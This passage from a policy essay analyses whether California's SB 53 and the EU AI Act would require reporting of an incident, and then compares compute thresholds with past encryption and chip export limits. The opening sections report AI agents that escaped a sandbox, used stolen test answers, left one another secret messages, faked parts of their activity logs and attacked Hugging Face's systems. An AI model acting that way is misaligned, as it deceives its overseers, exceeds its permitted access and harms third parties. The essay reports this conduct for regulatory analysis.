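| Deception of the developer | The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means, without hiding anything |
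| Outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not deception or an attack on a real company | The test did encourage hacking, with safeguards off |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | The models carried out a cyberattack without human direction | The attack is a long way from mass injury or $1 billion in damage |

After Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, METR published findings that strengthened the case on deception. According to the local news site Mission Local, METR found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

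Sources disagree about the second element. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, so Arnold and Llerena's reading fits it better.

The third element is the hardest to satisfy. California's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks by models without meaningful human oversight, so the attack was the right kind of event. But a developer would still have to conclude that it materially raised the risk of harm on an enormous scale. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes developers judge how serious an incident is before they report it, although governments want the reports so that they can assess this themselves.

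A compulsory report might also have contained very little. The statute, as the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. California allows 15 days to file the report and New York allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. OpenAI published a fuller account eight days after the attack ended.

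However, voluntary disclosure let OpenAI decide what outsiders could examine. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

### The incident definition or the compute threshold?

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has explained the gap differently, saying that California's own review attributed it to the law's threshold of 10^26 training operations. This is possible in principle, because the fourth category applies only to a "frontier model". If neither of OpenAI's models exceeded 10^26 operations in training, the attack could not qualify, whatever the models did.

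Officials' statements only partly settle the question. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He could have meant a threshold for compute or for the seriousness of the incident. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which suggests that it was thinking about the type of incident.

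OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI. But GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype may not exceed it, because a developer's newer models don't always use more compute than its older ones.

On the public evidence, the incident definition is a better explanation than the compute threshold, though compute may have been a second obstacle. If California dropped the threshold but kept its definition of an incident, OpenAI could still argue that it had nothing to report. If California instead kept the threshold and required a report whenever a model broke into another company's systems, OpenAI's duty to report would depend on the unpublished compute totals.

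SB 1047, the vetoed bill, supports this conclusion. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, believes it would have covered the attack. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The definition didn't require deception. But SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, so it would have missed the attack if both models were below that figure.

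California may change both parts of its law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November that include wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies.

OpenAI has asked for a narrower change. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording would cover the Hugging Face attack, but not a model that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring and left other companies alone, even though this could be an earlier warning of the same problem.

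### Internal use in California and the EU

The California Legislature expected incidents mostly after release. The opening findings of its *California SB 53* (2025) describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts". But the law's definition of catastrophic risk also includes risk from a developer's own development and use of a model, and large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use.

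Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes the timetable as every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These confidential summaries can inform the state about unreleased models, but they are a poor warning system because a developer that submitted one in June might have nothing more to send until September. Since the duty covers "any assessment", a company can also report less by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena would address this incentive by setting minimum requirements for the assessments.

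Most duties under the EU AI Act begin when a company places a model or system on the market or puts a system into service. A company places a model or system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU as part of its business, even for free. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use in the EU or starts using it there itself, in either case for the system's intended purpose.

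Putting a system into service can therefore include using it internally. A bank that builds software to rank its own job applicants has put a system into service without selling anything. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models depend instead on placing the model on the market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Under one of its recitals, the model duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

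If a model reaches the market, EU duties also cover its development. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its main pre-training run, and the code of practice requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. If OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, it probably had to report that model's part in the attack. The more capable prototype probably fell outside the Act because OpenAI never meant to sell it. A distinction based on sales plans makes sense in consumer protection, but it didn't protect Hugging Face, which wasn't a customer.

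### Open weights and the last moment of control

Release matters most for models with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, add filters, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies on other people's computers.

Users can also remove the safeguards a developer trained into the model. In 2023 Gade and colleagues stripped most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A legal duty that begins when someone misuses such a model may apply only to that person, who could be anonymous or in a country that won't cooperate.

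Regulators therefore have to look further ahead when writing a rule for open-weight release than for a hosted service. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version fell short of its threshold for High capability. A law could require this kind of test for every highly capable open-weight model. It would also need a larger safety margin than for a hosted model, because the developer can't withdraw an open-weight model if the test turns out to have underestimated it. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by offering the model as a hosted service for several months before releasing the weights.

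The compute threshold in SB 53 is a poor way to choose which open models to test. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the threshold would not have covered DeepSeek's latest models, although in US government tests they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Restricting open release can also take tools away from defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used open models to reconstruct the July attack. A restriction also achieves less if a developer abroad already offers an equally capable model. Wiener, who still wants stronger laws, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" for the models people can already download. This is a reason to judge each release by the danger it adds, which may be large for the first model with a new ability and small for later models with the same ability.

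### Existing law on hacking and liability

Supporters of use-based law can reply that breaking into a company's computers is already illegal, whether or not the intruder used AI, and that victims can sue. These laws don't have to define a frontier model, and they apply even if the model wasn't for sale. California's attorney general is investigating the OpenAI attack.

The main US law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is hard to apply here because it mostly punishes people who intentionally gain access without permission, and OpenAI didn't tell its models to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion would probably violate the Act if a foreign state had carried it out on purpose. The Act lets some victims sue for damages, but not for the negligent design of software.

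Hugging Face could instead sue for negligence under state law, arguing that OpenAI should have contained its models better. It would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and courts often limit claims for purely financial losses. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software but compensate only individuals. They also exempt a manufacturer that neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so they probably wouldn't cover the prototype either.

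Legislators could close much of this gap by making developers strictly liable for their models' unauthorised acts, with no need to prove carelessness. That would give a company a reason to contain a model from the first day of testing, and courts would not have to measure the model's training compute or ability. But liability works better alongside a duty to report than as a replacement for one, because the victim has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face learned who was responsible within days because OpenAI came forward, while a less sophisticated victim might never find out. Damages also deter less when the possible harm exceeds what the developer could pay. And with an open-weight model, a court would have to divide the blame between the developer and a user who removed the safeguards.

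### Evidence that would decide between the views

The most useful evidence would be a count of serious incidents and near misses at each stage, from training and internal testing to hosted service and open release. Each count would have to be divided by a common measure of activity, such as hours of work by AI agents, because a company that runs more tests will have more incidents even if each test is equally safe. Developers would also have to search their logs in the same way, because incidents can go unnoticed. Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

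Legislators could reasonably leave internal use to general law if unreleased models caused few incidents per hour and victims could identify the developer and recover their losses. If unreleased models caused incidents as often as released ones, or caused more severe ones, duties to contain and report would have to begin before release. For open weights, investigators would need to trace attacks to particular models and establish whether the attacker had removed safeguards, whether a hosted model would have refused, and whether the police could reach the attacker. If a high share of attackers used downloaded models and could not be traced, the case for testing before release would be stronger. New restrictions on open release would prevent much less harm if most attackers used hosted services, or open models no more capable than older ones.

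## Key lengths in cryptography export controls

The United States used a technical threshold to regulate encryption decades before any law counted the operations used to train an AI model. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the 1990s, the length of the key largely determined whether an American company could freely sell an encryption product abroad. The government wanted to protect signals intelligence, which depends on intercepting and reading foreign communications, so it attached the controls to the product's strength, measured in bits of key length.

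A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If a cipher has no design flaw, an attacker has to try the keys one after another, and each added bit doubles the number to try:

40 bits: 2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 keys

56 bits: 2^56 ≈ 7.2 × 10^16 keys

A 56-bit key has 65,536 (2^16) times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key.

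Key lengths are comparable only between ciphers of the same kind. Public-key systems, which let two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line, depend on problems such as factoring a very large number. There are much faster ways to solve these problems than guessing, so public keys have to be longer. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, equate a 64-bit secret key with a public key of about 650 bits. So the export rules set a separate limit of 512 bits for public keys.

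### From 40 bits to any length

| Date | Rule | Key length allowed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | US allowance for mass-market software | 40 bits | The product uses one of two approved ciphers |
| 30 December 1996 | US transitional rule | 56 bits | The exporter commits to key recovery |
| 3 December 1998 | Wassenaar Arrangement (33 countries) | 56 bits, or 64 for mass-market products | None at international level |
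| 14 January 2000 | US liberalisation | Any | The customer is not a government, or the product is "retail" |

Until 1983, every export of cryptography from the United States needed an individual licence from the State Department, which classed encryption as a munition. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study requested by Congress, describes how the government gradually relaxed this policy. A 1992 allowance for 40-bit keys moved some mass-market software to the Commerce Department's lighter regime. The Council attributes the allowance to an agreement between the government and the Software Publishers Association, while Diffie and Landau say the industry party was RSA Data Security, which owned both approved ciphers.

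The conditions were meant to stop companies from building a stronger product out of permitted parts. Software could not pass the same data through both approved ciphers, users could not alter the key length, and the public key that protected the exchange of secret keys could not exceed 512 bits. A vendor also had to encrypt test data with a key from the State Department to show that its product used the approved cipher correctly. The department published these conditions in a newsletter and could change them without public comment.

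The National Research Council found no specific analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The limit was weak from the start, since a 1992 personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to decrypt a message to Netscape's online shop in eight days. An undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in January 1996 with a single $83,000 computer.

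But even 40-bit encryption could obstruct an intelligence agency. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, so weak encryption on a few per cent of the world's traffic would have been a formidable barrier. The harm the government feared depended on how many people used encryption as well as how strong it was, and key length measures only strength.

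### Fifty-six bits, in exchange for key recovery

The next limit matched the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the US government had adopted in 1977. In November 1996 President Clinton ordered officials to move non-military encryption off the munitions list. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) did so on 30 December. On the same day, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration set out the new terms in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996).

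For two years, a company could export 56-bit products if it committed to making or selling products with key recovery, which would let officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's knowledge. The company had to submit a business plan and meet its milestones to renew the permission every six months. Permission to export a 56-bit product therefore depended on the company's plans for other products. The government was also using the 56-bit limit to bargain for access to encrypted data, so the limit no longer marked a strength it considered safe to export.

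The American government dropped the key-recovery commitment for 56-bit products in late 1998. That December, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed on common limits. According to the USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998), they removed controls on encryption at or below 56 bits and extended them to mass-market software above 64 bits, which the group had not previously controlled. The agreement thus relaxed controls on some products and tightened them on others. The American government called the extension closing a loophole, while the German government presented the agreement as a relaxation in a statement reproduced in *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998).

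The German statement also said that controls would apply from "at least 56 bits". The control list says "in excess of 56 bits", which excludes DES because its key is 56 bits long. A further clause excludes parity bits, which only help to detect errors, from the key length. If they counted, a DES key would be 64 bits long and the list would cover it. A key length, like a total of training operations, is precise only once a rule specifies what to count.

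### The machine that broke DES

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recommended that products with 56-bit DES be easily exportable. The Council thought DES was "good enough" for most purposes and would probably remain so for a decade, because only highly motivated and well-funded organisations could sustain a search of all possible keys.

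It was too optimistic. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonprofit civil-liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours. It had built its machine in less than a year for under $250,000. EFF reported a speed of more than 88 billion keys a second, and an account by the machine's designers, now hosted by the chip company Rambus, gives more than 92 billion. At 90 billion keys a second, a full search takes:

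56 bits: (7.2 × 10^16) ÷ (9 × 10^10) ≈ 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

40 bits: (1.1 × 10^12) ÷ (9 × 10^10) ≈ 12 seconds

On average, a search finds the right key halfway through, so a 56-bit search would usually take between four and five days. EFF was lucky and found its key after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. EFF's *Cracking DES* records that in January 1999 the same machine, working with nearly 100,000 computers over the internet, won another contest in just over 22 hours.

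The new 64-bit limit for mass-market products allowed 256 times as many possible keys as DES, so a full search on EFF's machine would have taken about six and a half years. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical standards, still considered 64 bits too weak. The IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998) estimated that, after a modest investment, a company or criminal group could break a 64-bit cipher in less than a day for about $2,500 each time. That cost looks too low for 1998, because searching every 64-bit key in a day would have taken about 2,400 machines like EFF's. The board's prediction that the cost would keep falling was better founded.

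### The number that survived

In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed exports of encryption products with any key length to non-government users, except in countries such as Iran and North Korea that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Companies could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments, but needed a licence to sell them other encryption products. Most exporters had to submit a product for technical review and could normally ship it to non-government users after 30 days. People who published free source code only had to tell the bureau where to find it, or send a copy.

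The rule kept using key lengths of 56, 64 and 512 bits to exempt the weakest products from most of these procedures. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later removed the 64-bit ceiling on mass-market treatment, according to a BIS summary. But the American control list still uses 56 bits, along with 512 bits for common public-key systems and 112 bits for those based on elliptic curves, according to BIS's *Key Length*. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list, which includes amendments from 2025, also uses 56 bits.

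The key-length limit no longer separates strong encryption from weak. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which replaced DES, uses keys of at least 128 bits, so almost every modern product exceeds the limit. Officials now distinguish between products mainly through exceptions, such as those for mass-market goods and particular functions.

Some newer ciphers don't fit the older key-length thresholds. In 2019 the United States added post-quantum cryptography, which aims to resist attack by quantum computers, to its control list (Federal Register, 2019). The list identifies these ciphers by the mathematical problems they rely on and sets no minimum key length. One of its examples was SIKE. In 2022 Castryck and Decru broke a version of SIKE in about an hour on one processor core. Naming a technique let regulators cover ciphers they couldn't measure in bits, but they also covered one that turned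 out to offer almost no protection.

### FREAK and Logjam

Part of the harm from the export limits became visible only in 2015. When a browser connects to a secure website, it and the server first agree on which ciphers to use. In the 1990s American software companies added weak "export-grade" options so that foreign customers could connect, and many server operators never turned them off.

In March 2015 Beurdouche and colleagues disclosed the FREAK attack, in which someone positioned between a browser and a server alters the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit public key, and a flawed browser accepts it though it never requested one. The attacker can then factor the key and read or change the traffic. Factoring took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, and many servers used the same weak key until they were restarted,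 so an attacker could spread the cost over many victims. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that about 26 per cent of all secure web servers were vulnerable, as were 37 per cent of those with browser-trusted certificates.

Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) described Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing keys. The flaw was in the protocol itself, so the attack didn't need a faulty browser. About 8.4 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After a week of computation on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

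These percentages count servers that were open to attack, and nobody knows how often criminals or spies took advantage. Both attacks exploited the 512-bit limit on key exchange in the 1992 conditions, fifteen years after the government had stopped requiring it for most exports. The limit was meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but it also left Americans exposed. The FREAK team demonstrated its attack on the public website of the National Security Agency, which had helped negotiate the 40-bit deal.

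### Why the rule gave way

Faster hardware is only part of the explanation. The National Research Council assumed that computing speed for a given price doubled every 18 months. Adding one bit to a key offsets each doubling, so between 1992 and 2000 a 40-bit limit needed to rise only to about 45 or 46 bits to remain as hard to break. The increase to 56 bits offset 24 years of progress at that rate. Faster hardware did publicly expose the weakness of short keys, and EFF's machine showed that a sudden advance could beat the trend. But a government that worries only about hardware can keep raising the limit, as the Council recommended.

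A higher limit on key length would not have solved the problem of foreign supply. By March 1996 the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones, and considered the foreign ones comparable in quality. The National Research Council was more cautious, noting that very few foreign companies offered encryption built into ordinary software and concluding that American controls had slowed the spread of cryptography. So in 1996 foreign competition was more a threat than an established fact. The Bureau of Export Administration exempted encryption from its usual review of foreign availability, citing the president's finding that exports could cause harm even where comparable products were available abroad.

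Free software was harder to control because there was often no manufacturer to license. In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press meanwhile published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The December 1996 rule covered source code on a disk but not the same code in print. Diffie and Landau also point out that if an open-source program left the United States without encryption, foreign programmers could easily add it.

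The courts put pressure on the government without striking down the rule. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that the licensing requirement violated the right to free speech because it restricted the publication of code. He won in the district court and on appeal, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. After the government issued its new rules in 2000, it persuaded the court to declare the case moot.

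Commercial pressure best explains why the government loosened the controls when it did. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Maintaining two versions of a product was expensive, so companies often sold the one with weaker encryption at home too. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed five committees and was heading for a vote in the House of Representatives when the administration announced that it would make similar changes. According to Diffie and Landau, the administration conceded but kept the discretion that a new statute would have removed. Both worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in freer exports, but the sequence of events supports their account. Competition between governments led to another change in 2000. The European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners in June, and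 the United States made a similar change in July.

### Exemptions for banks and other users

Export controls on encryption always depended on more than key length. To protect the financial system, the government let companies export encryption of any strength if it was designed only for banking or money transactions. Products that only checked a user's identity or detected changes to data also faced lighter controls. In practice, American-controlled companies abroad could usually get licences for stronger products for their own use.

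These exemptions expanded while the government was still arguing about key lengths. In September 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) allowed exports of encryption with any key length to banks and financial institutions in listed countries. A second rule with the same title, *Encryption Items* (1998), dated 31 December, extended relief to American subsidiaries, insurers, medical users and online merchants. The 2000 rule replaced most of this list with a general distinction between governments and everyone else.

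A product's user and purpose were better guides to the government's concern than the strength of its encryption. As Diffie and Landau observe, a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar transfer is indistinguishable from one good enough for a top-secret message. But categories of user have unclear boundaries. Officials had to decide whether a partly state-owned telephone company counted as a government, and exporters sometimes couldn't tell whether a foreign customer was under American control. An exemption could also fail because people didn't trust it. Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, seemed to qualify for the lighter rules, but it could also encrypt messages. According to the National Research Council, most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic code to avoid breaking the law, which made it less useful for checking identities, the purpose the exemption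 protected.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The encryption limit capped the strength of the products a company could sell without a licence, whereas a compute threshold such as the EU's selects models for closer inspection. A badly chosen number therefore does less damage in AI law, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold doesn't have to build a worse product. The threshold is also unlikely to leave behind anything like export-grade keys. The encryption experience applies more directly to proposals that would forbid work based on compute, such as the pause on "advanced" AI in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

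Over time, a fixed key limit also becomes too strict, while a fixed compute threshold becomes too lenient. A 40-bit product that took a month to break in 1992 took 12 seconds in 1998, so the products exempt from control became too weak to protect anyone. AI models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable as training methods improve. An outdated key limit therefore mainly harmed the people who used the exempt products, while an outdated compute threshold can expose the public to models that nobody has to examine.

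Key length is also a much better measure of strength than compute is of capability. For a sound cipher, anyone can calculate how much work one more bit adds for an attacker, whereas the effect of ten times more training compute depends on the data and methods. The export controls failed despite this advantage, mainly because strength didn't separate the government's intelligence targets from banks, shops and ordinary users. A more exact measure of an AI model's capability would have the same limitation wherever the danger depends on who uses the model.

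AI regulators have more control over supply than encryption regulators did. A single programmer could write strong encryption at home, but training a leading model requires thousands of scarce chips, which governments have tried to control by restricting those above a set performance level. This advantage shrinks once a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can copy them as easily as they copied Pretty Good Privacy. A law restricting publication of the weights might also face a free-speech challenge like Bernstein's. The opinion in that case was withdrawn, so it set no binding precedent even for source code.

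Political pressure to correct a compute threshold is also likely to differ from the pressure to correct the key-length limit. Companies that lost sales to the 40-bit limit had a strong reason to lobby for a higher one, and their customers could see that the products were weak. A developer whose capable model falls below a compute threshold gains from the error and has little reason to report it, although Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold. Companies whose outdated models remain above the threshold do have a reason to complain, so most lobbying may push it up even when dangerous models are appearing below it.

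## Performance limits in computer and chip export controls

While the United States was limiting the length of encryption keys, it was also limiting the speed of the computers that American companies could sell abroad. Officials feared that foreign governments would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, or to simulate explosions without holding a test that others could detect. The United States still restricts exports based on computing performance, though since 2022 it has concentrated on AI chips. Over more than thirty years, it has repeatedly changed both the limit and the way it measures performance.

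### Speed limits for computers

The measure of the 1990s was composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated it from a machine's specifications without running any software. They counted the arithmetic operations a processor could complete in a second, and gave less weight to operations on short numbers. An operation on numbers of w bits had a weight of:

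L = 1/3 + w/96

A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. If several processors shared one memory, the first counted in full and each of the others as three-quarters, so a computer with two processors of 1,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) each was rated at 1,750 MTOPS. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), cautioned in *Export Controls* (1998) that the figure indicated raw performance, not how fast a machine would run a given program.

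The limits below come mainly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. The first two applied to exports generally. The limits from 1996 onward are for civilian buyers in "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Date | Limit above which an export needed a licence (MTOPS) | Time until the next change |
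|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | About 2 years |
| 1994 | 1,500 | About 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 3½ years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 7 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Under 5 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 1 year |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 4 years, until a new metric replaced it |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Faster chips explain only part of this. If computing speed for a given price doubled every 18 months, as the National Research Council assumed in its study of encryption, it rose about a hundredfold in that time. The rest probably came from servers with many processors and from looser policy after the Cold War.

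In 1991, before the first limit in the table was set, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete. Congress still wrote one into law in November 1997. The statute, reproduced in the U.S. Code, required exporters to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and to get a licence if any of four departments objected. The president could raise the figure, but only after justifying the change to Congress and waiting six months.

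In July 1999 President Clinton announced that the notification limit would rise to 6,500 MTOPS. Apple introduced its Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, at the end of August, during the six-month wait. The slowest model ran at 400 million cycles a second, and a unit designed for graphics and sound could perform eight 32-bit operations in each cycle. That alone gives roughly:

400 × 8 × 2/3 ≈ 2,100 MTOPS

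Apple could sell the computer to most civilian buyers in tier 3 after giving notice, but needed a licence to sell it to military buyers. Its television advert nevertheless showed the computer surrounded by tanks and claimed that the government had classified it as a weapon. The computer's score also exaggerated its military value, because its main processor would have scored at most about 800 MTOPS on 64-bit numbers, which matter more for scientific simulation. By 2004 most new desktops scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit.

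### Where control could work

The government had a better way to set the limit than waiting for desktops to catch up. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) looked for a range of performance in which control was both useful and feasible. Their 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, restates the conditions for such a range: some important military problems require fast computers, some countries of concern have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible.

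The last condition sets a lower bound on the limit. Below a certain speed, computers are so cheap, small and common that no government can keep track of them. The upper bound depends on the military applications that need faster computers, because a limit above their requirements would let buyers run those applications on uncontrolled machines. A useful limit lies between the two bounds, and none remains if the lower bound rises above the requirements of every important application.

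In 1995 the researchers expected controls below about 7,000 MTOPS to become ineffectual. Their study formed much of the basis for the policy Clinton announced that October, and 7,000 became the limit for civilian users in tier 3 countries. But GAO found that the study lacked evidence for its conclusion that computers had become uncontrollable, and that it had not assessed whether countries of concern could use them for military purposes. The government therefore had little information about the uses it would no longer control.

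Later increases had the same weakness. GAO testified in May 2000 that the executive branch had not clearly explained which security interests it was protecting at each performance level. When the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO reported that the justification had focused on the availability of such computers. According to IT World Canada, the administration expected large numbers of fast machines to reach the market in early 2002, mainly systems with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. McLoughlin and Fergusson put a popular 32-processor server at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit.

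A military use can remain dangerous even when the computer it needs is widely available. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter, for example, on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, less than half the power of the Power Mac. But requiring a licence for such a computer achieves nothing if the buyer can get an equivalent one elsewhere. Availability was a good reason to drop an unenforceable limit, but officials couldn't use it to decide where a limit was still worth enforcing.

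### Clusters and the 2006 formula

Buyers could also link several computers below the limit to make a faster one. In 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that Chinese users were already doing this. Exporters couldn't easily prevent it, because each machine was legal when it shipped and buyers linked them later.

Reports by GAO, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Defense Science Board in 2000 and 2001 recommended abandoning MTOPS. CSIS also wanted to end the controls. It thought no other measure would work, because a computer was no longer a single, stand-alone product. Officials also considered counting processors or restricting the network equipment that connected computers. But experts disagreed about what counted as one processor, and much of the network equipment was cheap and available from other countries.

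The replacement arrived in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted adjusted peak performance (APP), which the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed the previous December. APP counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, because short operations had exaggerated the scientific performance of cheap processors by up to a factor of two. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the peak rate R, in trillions of operations per second, by a weight W, and adds up the results:

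APP = Σ (W × R)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for others. At the new limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, a vector supercomputer needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while a cluster of ordinary processors needed one only above 2.5 trillion. The bureau had thus included architecture in its measure of performance. It chose 0.3 to roughly approximate how well the two kinds of machine performed on a range of tasks.

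The new formula did not stop anyone from building a cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that Chinese clusters of ordinary processors already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers, and concentrated on specialised machines that it could still control. In June, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government's explanation again fell short of what the 1997 law required. By the early 2020s the Wassenaar members had raised the limit to 70 weighted teraflops, more than 90 times the 2006 figure, but they still used the same formula.

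### Chips built to the 2022 limits

APP was designed for scientific computing, while AI developers mostly use 16-bit or shorter numbers. In October 2022 the United States therefore introduced separate limits for AI chips. A chip needed a licence for export to China if its processing score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data exchange rate was relevant because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

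The processing score is now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula multiplies by two because each step is a multiplication and an addition. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. The A100, introduced in 2020 by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, can perform 156 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers:

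2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 was 4 per cent above the processing limit and exactly at the limit for data exchange. Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia announced the A800 for the Chinese market, with the same processing performance but a data exchange speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar change to the newer and faster H100 to produce the H800. This was legal because both products were below one of the two limits.

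The H800 was still very useful. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that chips below the 2022 limits also had to be controlled because they could still train advanced AI with military applications.

### Performance density

The 2023 rule dropped the data-exchange test, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data. The rule also added a test based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also faced the strictest controls if its density was 5.92 or more.

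The density limit stops manufacturers from avoiding the processing limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. If Nvidia cut the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,664, well below 4,800. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be about 6.0 and the rule would cover it. To lower the density enough to escape the rule, a manufacturer has to spread the same performance over more silicon, which costs more.

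The rule also had a lower band for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Companies could send these to China if they notified the bureau and officials raised no objection within 25 days.

The table applies both rules to five Nvidia chips, using the company's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Data exchange (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
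|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
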